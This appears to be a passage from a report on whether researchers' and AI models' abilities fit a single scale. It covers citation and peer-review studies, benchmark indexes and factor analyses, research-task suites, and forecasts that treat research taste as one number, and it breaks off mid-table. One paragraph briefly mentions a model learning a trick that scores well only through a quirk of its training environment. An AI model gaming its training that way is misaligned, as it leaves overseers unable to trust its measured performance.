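Even if the eight abilities are separate, they give each researcher a single number for output, because every paper combines them in the same way. But the ranking can change when the work changes. Suppose Fay is twice as likely as average to find a good problem and half as likely to recognise a worthwhile result, and Gus is the reverse. They publish equally often. If a laboratory director gives them both good problems, skill at finding problems no longer matters, and Gus publishes four times as much as Fay.

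### Who does what on a team

In most sciences, the members of a team divide the research tasks among themselves. Many journals print a statement of what each author contributed, and Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020), in *Task specialization across research careers*, used these statements to study how researchers specialise. They started with 70,694 medical and life-science papers from the PLoS journals, which sort contributions into five types: designing the experiments, performing them, analysing the data, supplying materials or tools, and writing the paper.

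Most papers elsewhere lacked such statements, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict contributions from facts such as an author's position in the author list, the number of authors and the years since the author's first publication. They then applied it to the careers of 222,925 scientists and looked for typical profiles. "Leaders" mostly design and write, but they also do much of the other work except experiments. "Specialised" researchers perform experiments and analyse data. "Supporting" researchers score low on nearly every contribution.

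Design and writing had a correlation of 0.71, but the other contributions correlated only weakly. Researchers with different profiles also had very different careers.

| Profile at the earlier stage | Early career to mid-career | Mid-career to late career |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 84% | 37% |
| Specialised | 30% | 1% |
| Supporting | 16% | 2% |

The percentages show the share of scientists who reached the next stage, with mid-career starting 15 years after the first publication and late career starting after 30. Fewer people may have given up than the percentages suggest, because someone who first published in 2005 could not have reached late career by 2020.

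These roles are not the same as abilities. Of the scientists who reached the late-career stage, 98% had been specialised as juniors, so many leaders had once done the experiments themselves. A junior scientist may perform experiments because the head of the laboratory assigns them. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues also found that most men had the leader profile and that women were more often specialised, but a man may lead where an equally able woman doesn't. The model uses seniority and author order as inputs, which builds some of the pattern into its predictions. However, it misclassified only 6–8% of contributions when tested on papers with known statements.

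The study shows that researchers' records reflect different kinds of work and that careers reward one kind far more, though it doesn't prove that designing and performing experiments take separate talents. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, a case study of a British university, describes people with unique knowledge of one instrument or model who would be hard for their groups to replace. They had no permanent posts, so many funders would not let them lead grants, and a ranking by grants led would put them near the bottom.

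### How far reviewers agree

Experts can judge work directly instead of counting citations. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice tested whether such judgements agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat.

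| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but they agreed on only about half of the papers that either one accepted. They agreed least on which papers were the best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at another conference, ICLR. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per committee, matches the disagreement that NeurIPS found that year.

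This inconsistency also affects rankings of researchers. If two equally good researchers each submit four borderline papers, and each paper has an even chance of acceptance, they will have different numbers of papers accepted 73% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against judging individuals by how many papers they have at top conferences.

Whether this disagreement counts against a single scale depends on its cause. If a paper has one true quality and reviewers misjudge it at random, averaging more reviews reduces the error, and papers can still be ranked on a single scale. Different priorities, like those of the judges who ranked Ada, Ben and Cleo, do not average out in this way. A reviewer who cares most about rigour and one who cares most about originality may rank the same two papers in opposite orders without either being mistaken. Adding reviewers then only establishes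 which order that mix of reviewers prefers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers who had handled the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Some committees had missed a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other committee found. In other cases, experts saw the same contribution and disagreed about its value.

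The chairs also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. Different priorities are a more likely explanation than careless reading, because co-authors know their papers well, although some of the papers may have been too similar in quality to rank.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a review score is subjective. They split each score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, a part for how generous the reviewer is, and a remainder specific to one reviewer's view of one paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, the remainder made up about half of the variation. It includes both random error and differences in reviewers' priorities, and separating them would take more data, such as the same reviewer scoring the same paper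 twice.

Differences between individual reviewers may account for more than half of the variance in scores. If they accounted for half, the average scores of two committees of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and move their scores closer together, which makes them appear to agree more than they did independently.

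The two chairs suspect that some of the inconsistency arose because reviewers weighted the criteria differently. The 2014 form asked reviewers to comment separately on quality, clarity, originality and significance, but to give only one overall score. The chairs suggest scoring each criterion separately and agreeing on the weights in advance. This would make decisions more consistent, but only because the committee would have chosen a scale.

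Reviewers' scores and citations don't measure the same thing either. Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, the correlation between the quality score and the logarithm of later citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Accepted papers all scored fairly high, which leaves less room for a correlation. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22, so reviewers were somewhat better at spotting papers that few people would cite. Yet one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence predicted citations best, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to build on.

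### Whether one great strength is enough

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, takes nearly the opposite view to McGill. In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, he argues that an AI researcher can be world-class by being very good at one part of the job. He says only a researcher's best five works count, so dozens of failed projects do no harm. He has seen game-changing researchers with terrible presentation skills and no political sense, and he knows a top researcher who probably couldn't pass a basic coding interview. He contrasts this with football, where one mistake by a defender can lose the match, and with the piano, where a concert player must master every part of a concerto.

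Wei and McGill can both be right if a team makes up for a researcher's weaknesses. Readers of McGill's post pointed out that a collaborator can clear a hurdle that would stop someone working alone, and a researcher who codes badly can work with people who code well. Some weaknesses on Wei's list, such as poor political sense, are not among Shockley's hurdles. Bad judgement about which results are real would be much harder for a team to make up for.

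The evidence on roles supports only part of Wei's argument. In the life sciences, researchers who specialised in experiments and analysis were far less likely than leaders to have lasting careers, so being good at those tasks did not protect them. Leaders did well without doing many experiments, which fits Wei's view, but they contributed heavily to everything else. AI may be different, because a researcher there can become famous for a widely used benchmark or a well-trained model.

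Wei's claim that consistency doesn't matter has less support, at least in physics. Q, which averages over all of a physicist's papers, identified Nobel laureates better than their most-cited paper did. If only the peaks counted, the most-cited paper should have done best. The test is imperfect because Wei counts five works rather than one, and most failed projects never become papers. But Sinatra and colleagues also found that the biggest hits tended to come from people whose other papers were well cited.

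Wei's examples are also all people who succeeded. Knowing whether one exceptional strength is enough would require counting the researchers who had such a strength and failed. His argument is most convincing for someone whose strength is rare enough that others will build a team around it.

### Past work and future tasks

Citation counts give a rough ranking of researchers within one field. The ranking is reliable when the gaps are large and each person has many papers, and it predicts some later recognition. It doesn't extend easily across fields, because citation habits differ. Dividing each researcher's count by the average for their field shows how they compare with their colleagues, but not whether a leading ecologist is a better researcher than a leading chemist.

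Researchers cannot be ranked on a single scale by how useful they will be on a task that nobody has specified. Suppose a group has a 90% chance of clearing each of Shockley's hurdles except writing, where its chance is 30%. About 14% of its ideas then become papers. Two people apply to join, and the group can assign each hurdle to whoever is best at it.

Hana has a 95% chance of clearing each hurdle except writing, where her chance is also 30%. Working alone, she would publish 21% of her ideas. Ivo has a 90% chance at writing and a 50% chance at each of the other hurdles, so alone he would publish 0.7% of his. Hana would raise the group's rate from 14% to 21%, and Ivo would raise it to 43%. Judged by what they would publish alone, Hana is about 30 times as productive as Ivo, yet he would add more than four times as much to this group. In a group that already had a good writer, Hana would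 be the better choice.

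## Whether AI systems' abilities fit one scale

AI systems are easier to compare than researchers, because anyone can give hundreds of models the same tests. Most of these tests rank the models in much the same order. This regularity lets Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combine a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

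### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped function from mElo, which here gives a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and gentle if they range from easy to hard.

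The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23% and GPT-5 88%. With a slope of 6, they should score 8% and 98%.

Models from different years have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones would have been too hard for old models. Models from the years in between link the old and new benchmarks. If one of them scores 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, the gap indicates how much harder the new one is. A recent model tested only on the new benchmark can then go on the same scale as an early model tested only on the old one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared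 errors. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, and fixed its slope at 1. The published index is scaled differently. Epoch AI provides curves that convert index values into expected scores on each benchmark.

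### What a good fit can hide

Each benchmark has its own slope, so one model's lead over another can be wider on some benchmarks than on others. But if one number were enough and all the slopes were positive, the model with the higher capability would score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise.

The formula fits well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for about 81% of the variance on average (R² = 0.81). On benchmarks with more than 25, the average was 71%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores, so this is a weaker test than predicting new results. The estimated capabilities also tracked METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

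A fit like this depends heavily on the differences between weak and strong models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, but the ten most capable models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other. At the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year, that is less than five months of progress. The index can correctly predict that GPT-5 will outscore GPT-4 on almost any benchmark and still be a poor guide to which of the top ten models is best at a particular job.

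Some of the formula's largest errors depended on which company made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things. They also say that a single number can't fully describe what AI can do, and that they chose one for simplicity.

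The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmarks, just as the gap between Dana and Emil depended on the mix of contests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, and that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering.

### Counting the dimensions

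The index assumes that models' benchmark scores vary along one dimension. Principal-component analysis estimates how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first sum captures much more variation than the others and gives every benchmark a positive weight, the scores have a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests.

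In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

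Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the other end. This component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data, and the remaining components looked like noise. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

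*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a much stronger first component, which explained 90% of the variance. It used only 19 models and five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, science and short programming tasks. Epoch AI's data also included vision and long agentic tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed far more data, from over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which specifies a structure of hidden abilities in advance and tests how well it reproduces the results. To compare structures, they predicted answers that they had held back and calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guesswork gives 0.5, and a single general ability reached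 0.90. Adding a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks raised the figure to 0.95, so the general ability accounted for most of the improvement over guesswork, but not all of it. Many of the models are variants of a few base models, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

### Why everything improves at once

A general factor can appear in models' scores even if the models have no general ability. Suppose models have two skills, and developers raise the average level of both from 0 to 100 over five years. On each skill, individual models deviate from the average of their time by about 10 points, and deviations on one skill are uncorrelated with deviations on the other. Across all five years, the two skills have a correlation of 0.89, and the first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance. Among models from a single year, the correlation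 is 0.25, and the first component accounts for 63% of the variance.

Psychologists would get a similar result if they tested children aged 4 to 16 together. Older children read better and run faster, so reading and running would correlate strongly even though they are different abilities. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40–60% of the variance in their scores, according to Krakauer. His 90% figure for AI models is not directly comparable because it includes years of progress.

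Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI also warns that comparing models of widely different ability can raise these correlations. The scores for METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

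Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date, which alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the first component still captured 77% of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive. So models that scored above the trend on one benchmark tended to score above it on the others.

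Model size is one likely reason. Developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and subtracting a trend over time does not remove that difference. In Hardy and colleagues' data, about 40% of the variance was linked to size. But progress from scaling on one benchmark could come with worse performance on another.

Krakauer also sees signs of growing specialisation, but the evidence is thin. The first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, but the later group has only four models. Most correlations also turned negative once he removed the first component, mostly as a result of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero. Five such sets of scores will have an average correlation of around −0.25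 whatever the models' abilities are, and he found −0.24. Competition mathematics stayed linked to graduate-level science, and school arithmetic to programming, which is more informative, though it also comes from only 19 models.

Overlap between tests can also produce a general factor. If one benchmark requires reading, algebra and chemistry, and another requires reading, algebra and law, scores on the two will correlate even if all four skills are separate.

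Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, raising a single underlying ability makes a model better at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

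In a deep world, a model that gets better at programming should also get better at choosing research questions. In a contingent world, developers have to train the second skill separately, which is difficult if good choices of question are hard to score. The general factor alone therefore doesn't show that models will improve at choosing questions as quickly as they improve at carrying out research.

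### Models compared with people

Factor analysis of models' scores describes only how the models differ from each other. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who prefer to measure many abilities separately, points out that it therefore misses any ability that all the models have or all of them lack. If every model had equally poor research taste, their scores on a test of taste would hardly vary, and a single factor could still explain nearly all the variance in their other scores.

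No single order of difficulty fits both people and language models. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions almost impossible, while for many language models the reverse has been true. A model can therefore exceed a human expert's average score on the benchmarks in an index and still fail at something the expert does without thinking.

The ADeLe Team note that different analyses have found one, two or three factors in language models. They attribute this mainly to models being replaced quickly and sets of benchmarks being too narrow. Human abilities have a more stable structure, so psychologists can study the same factors again decades later.

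### Eighteen scales instead of one

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates a question's demands on 18 scales, each running from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. GPT-4o applied the written criteria to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people.

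The researchers then build an ability profile, which lists a model's level on each scale. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they keep only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push that percentage below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change the estimate either, whereas a new model or benchmark can shift the whole Epoch scale.

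The 15 models in the study had clearly different strengths. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering were stronger in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, even when they were fairly small. A small reasoning model can therefore do better than a much larger model on a logic problem but worse on a history question.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scales help predict if a model will get a question right. For each model, they trained a simple program to make this prediction from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two programs that worked from the question's text. One used standard numerical representations of words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

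| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, ADeLe's figure fell to 0.75, and the other two methods lost far more accuracy. On new tasks, ADeLe's probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model.

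The gain over the fine-tuned model on new tasks is real but small, at 0.02. Because both comparison models used text as input, the comparison doesn't show how much better 18 scales are than one good measure of difficulty. Eighteen is probably more than necessary, since Zhou and colleagues got comparable predictions from the six most useful scales. Some scales also overlap heavily, with two pairs correlated above 0.8.

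*Nature* published the study in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) highlights the study's explanation for the dispute over whether AI can reason, which is that the two sides had been using tests that demand very different levels of reasoning. The models in the study are now old. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the researchers said they had too few very hard questions. None of the scales measures the ability to choose a question worth asking, because the benchmarks supply the questions.

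### A suite built from research work

A more direct test is to give AI systems pieces of research work and score each kind separately. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, did this with 82 tasks that researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students, wrote from their own experience. The tasks are of four kinds, which cut across the stages of a project:

- Context tasks require a feel for the field, for example to identify a paper's main contribution.
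- Mindset tasks require independent judgement, such as objecting to a bad instruction or giving up on a dead end.
- Interaction tasks involve using tools and working with people.
- Hands-on tasks include coding, setting up experiments and processing data.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. The table shows three of these combinations. The number of tasks of each kind is calculated from the percentages.

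| Kind of task | Claude Opus 4.7 in Mini-SWE-Agent | Qwen-3.6-Plus in Mini-SWE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (34) | 64.7% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Mindset (13) | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Interaction (21) | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Hands-on (14) | 57.1% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| All tasks (82) | 68.3% | 59.8% | 62.2% |

In the same harness, Opus 4.7 beats Qwen-3.6-Plus overall and by a wide margin on context, but Qwen-3.6-Plus does better on hands-on work. If the models' abilities fit one scale, the same model should lead on both. However, Qwen-3.6-Plus leads on hands-on work by only one task, solving nine of the 14 while Opus 4.7 solved eight. With so few tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about 13 points, so reversals like this would occur by chance even if the models differed in only one ability.

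One task asked the system to review a manuscript whose data were fabricated. All the reported results ended in identical decimal digits, which Wang and colleagues consider highly obvious to a human reader. Only Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed. The same model missed it in the Mini-SWE-Agent harness, although that pairing had the best overall score of the 16 model-harness combinations. An ability profile therefore describes a model and its harness together, although a single success could also be luck.

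The scores don't measure how far AI is behind people. The contributors deliberately wrote tasks that they expected agents to fail and people to find easy, so a score of 68.3% on this suite is weak evidence of performance on research in general. Opus 4.7 scored 76.9% on mindset and 57.1% on hands-on work, but the hands-on tasks may be harder, so the gap doesn't show that its judgement is better than its technical skill. Almost all the runs also took less than ten minutes, which is too short to test whether a system can keep a project on course.

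A larger suite could show whether the swap between Opus 4.7 and Qwen-3.6-Plus is real. It would need nearly 400 hands-on tasks, instead of 14, for a gap of seven percentage points to be two standard errors from zero.

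## Research taste as a single number in AI forecasts

Forecasting when AI will take over AI research requires some measure of how good people and machines are at it. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* says its writer knows of no good way to quantify "researcher quality". Forecasters have had to rely on small surveys and their own judgement instead. They find research taste the hardest quantity to estimate, and it has a large effect on their results.

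### Percentiles in *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the documents behind the *AI 2027* scenario, divides AI research into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation is much the same as execution. Selection, which they also call research taste, includes working out what results imply. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first, because code is plentiful as training data and easier to evaluate.

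In their central projection, the first AI system to outdo a company's best coder has the research taste of a human researcher at the 25th percentile. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* puts that system at the 50th percentile or higher.

To estimate how much research ability varies, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times faster overall, and 3.25 times when only experiment selection counted. The scenario's threefold gap in taste comes from this survey. They assumed that a company has one best researcher, but the person who chooses the best directions may not be the one who reads results most accurately.

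The forecast also extends the scale beyond people, defining a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best. Each gap multiplies progress by 3.25, so two gaps multiply it by about 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore raise their estimate of how much AI speeds up research from 25 times to 250 times. They think better experiment selection could eventually multiply progress by at least 1,000 relative to the best humans, which is nearly six gaps.

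### The formula in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, replaced the earlier forecast. It defines research taste as how good an AI is at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Coding is a separate skill, and the two come together in a product:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

How many experiments researchers can run depends on coding labour and computing power. Once computing power is the limit, faster coding helps less and less, but better taste still increases how much researchers learn from each experiment.

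A reader's summary of the model, posted under the article, gives the numbers for taste. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. For someone z standard deviations above the median,

taste = 3.7^(z/3.1)

Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. A researcher at the 25th percentile has a taste of 0.75 and one at the 90th has 1.7, so the two *AI 2027* documents differ by only about a quarter on the value of an experiment, though the formula matters much more at the top of the scale.

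In the model, an AI system's z rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the amount of computation that today's methods would need to train an equally capable model. The modellers estimated the slope from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various other measures. Using other measures this way is reasonable in Epoch AI's "deep" world, but much riskier in its "contingent" one, where developers would have to train taste separately.

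The slope largely determines whether AI research can keep accelerating through better taste alone. Software efficiency, S, is the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. Suppose taste grows as S^m while further improvements get harder as S^β. If coding and computing power are held fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). When m is larger than β, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity.

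It happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each took about 30% less time. The modellers attribute most of that change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste. That estimate, which matters most to this part of the forecast, is based on skills other than taste.

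### Nine standard deviations above the median

If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment, the model's exponential implies that one nine standard deviations above gets 3.7^(9/3), or about 50 times as much. The reader who wrote the summary had discussed the model with its developers for about an hour. The reader doubted that the exponential could continue that far, and had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find ideas 50 times better.

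The model puts a superintelligent AI researcher close to nine standard deviations above the median, at three median-to-best gaps, or 9.3 standard deviations. A factor of 3.7 per gap compounds to about 51 (3.7³). On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^18 would be at least nine standard deviations above the median, so the figure can't be tested against any human career.

One of the modellers replied that the full model has upper limits on taste, which make growth slower than exponential, but that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. The evidence was a survey of 12 people, which the modeller said to take "with a huge grain of salt". If the exponential is right, a standard deviation should be worth the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, giving a ratio of 1. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 if respondents were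 picturing 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were picturing 100.

These answers show how 12 respondents imagine the shape of the curve among people, but they don't support extending it from three standard deviations to nine. Kokotajlo and Lifland had justified that extension by arguing that returns to taste show no sharp decline among the best researchers, and that the unexplored part of a scale is probably about as long as the part already seen. They called this highly speculative, and were confident only that the ceiling probably doesn't happen to lie exactly at the best person so far.

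### Revisions in 2026

In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) went back to a single quantity, without distinguishing taste from software engineering. The writer treats the result as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast AI improves afterwards, because taste drives much of that later acceleration in the AI Futures Model.

The AI Futures forecasters kept taste separate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, August 2026) gave new estimates. The last column below is the cube of the multiplier, which gives the taste of a superintelligent AI researcher before any upper limit is applied.

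| Forecaster | Median-to-top multiplier | Slope of AI taste | Taste at three gaps above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 3.7 | 2.1 | 51 |
| Lifland, after | 4 | 2.3 | 64 |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 82 |
| Kokotajlo (unchanged) | 4 | 3 | 64 |

Lifland's multiplier rose by 8%, but the value at three gaps rose by 26%, so small disagreements about human researchers grow quickly when a forecaster extends the curve.

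The new estimates drew on an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, an Australian organisation. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. But Anthropic found that models did worse than human researchers at judging proposals for AI safety research. How AI compares with humans on taste seems to depend on which part of taste the test covers. Halstead also wondered whether "epistemics and alignment" might hold back the automation of coding if they improve more slowly than narrow technical capability. That would be another dimension, for which the forecasting model has no separate number.

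### Whether a percentile means the same in every field

A percentile of taste has a stable meaning only if the same people have good taste across most of AI research. The comment *Research is exploration* describes taste as rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments in a particular domain, and that become less useful as the field moves on to new kinds of problems. If that is right, someone with superb taste in training data might have ordinary taste in chip design. A company-wide percentile would then depend on the mix of projects, as with Dana and Emil's Elo scores.

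We don't know how far research taste carries over between domains. If it carries over well, a single percentile is a fair summary. Otherwise, an AI system could be at the 90th percentile in one subfield and the 20th in another, and its average would predict little about its taste in either.

Even within one field, the AI Futures definition of taste covers more than one ability. *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes exploration quality, which is choosing informative experiments, from modelling efficiency, which is drawing more general insight from each experiment. The definition includes both, but a machine could easily interpret results well and still keep choosing uninformative experiments.

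The reader who raised the nine standard deviations also questioned how the model combines people. In the model, AI systems replace every researcher whose taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the mean of everyone left. The reader thought the very best researchers contribute more than their share of a mean, because they can set the direction for others. The modeller answered that a different kind of average would be a minimal fix, which the team had run out of time to make, and added that the model doesn't really include ways human and AI taste might complement each other. Such ways are hard to include on a single scale, because a researcher with a lower score has no strength that the AI lacks.

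### Learning to learn chess

A LessWrong user argued that people are wrong to treat "ML research" as one skill that AI can improve at, and to expect the AI that concentrates on it to become the best at every particular task. The user compared this to someone who wants to become a chess grandmaster but, instead of studying openings or practising, plans to master the general skill of learning chess and then spend an hour on chess itself.

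Other users found the comparison unfair. A chess player has one goal, while developers want AI that can do many things, so a general ability to learn is worth more to them. Evolution also took far longer to produce a brain that can learn chess than any player spends on the game. One reply suggested that choosing what to learn next could be a general skill, the same in every subject. For example, an AI that understands a subject well enough to set a puzzle, but not yet to solve it, could train on that puzzle and then set a harder one.

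The user granted that this was plausible but expected the right lessons to differ between domains. Noticing that a training run has become unstable is much the same in every domain, but it takes knowledge of the subject to notice that a model has learned a trick that scores well only because of a quirk in its training environment. The user's view depended heavily on whether people can build a curriculum for a domain in which neither they nor the AI has much experience.

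If the user is right, developers can make a model good at any particular skill they choose but not at all skills, and progress will be spread over many specialised systems. The chess comparison doesn't prove this, since people do get better at learning, but it shows that a single slope for taste leaves out which domains developers decide to train for.

### The case for using few numbers

The modellers can fairly say that two numbers, one for coding and one for taste, are better than one. They acknowledge that many of their values are intuitive guesses. But they argue that anyone who forecasts AI has to combine many considerations somehow, and that a quantitative model does this openly, so readers can change the parameters they disagree with. A forecaster who relies on intuition instead still has to weigh coding against taste, but nobody else can inspect the weights.

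The reader who questioned the exponential also suggested that coding and taste might be two ends of one spectrum, running from small tasks to large ones, in which case one number may be enough for both.

A single number for taste can also be defended as an average over many projects. A company runs hundreds of experiments, and if the mix stays the same, an average predicts the total well even when it is wrong about each project. But the mix will probably change. Lifland expects that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could shift towards research that needs less computing power, and says the model doesn't include this. Such a shift would change the weights behind the average during the period the forecast covers.

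### If taste has two parts

*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, divides taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. If the two have a correlation of only 0.2 among researchers, their effects on the value of an experiment multiply, and a researcher three standard deviations above the median overall is worth 3.7 times the median, then being three standard deviations above the median in either part multiplies a researcher's value by 2.33. A researcher three standard deviations above the median in tactical taste would, on average, be only 0.6 standard deviations above it in strategic taste.

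Suppose AI starts at the human median in both tactical and strategic taste. Each year it gains three standard deviations in tactical taste, which developers can test with verifiable tasks, and a third of a standard deviation in strategic taste. After three years it is nine standard deviations above the human median in tactical taste and one above it in strategic taste.

| Who chooses the experiments | Tactical taste | Strategic taste | Value per experiment |
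|---|---|---|---|
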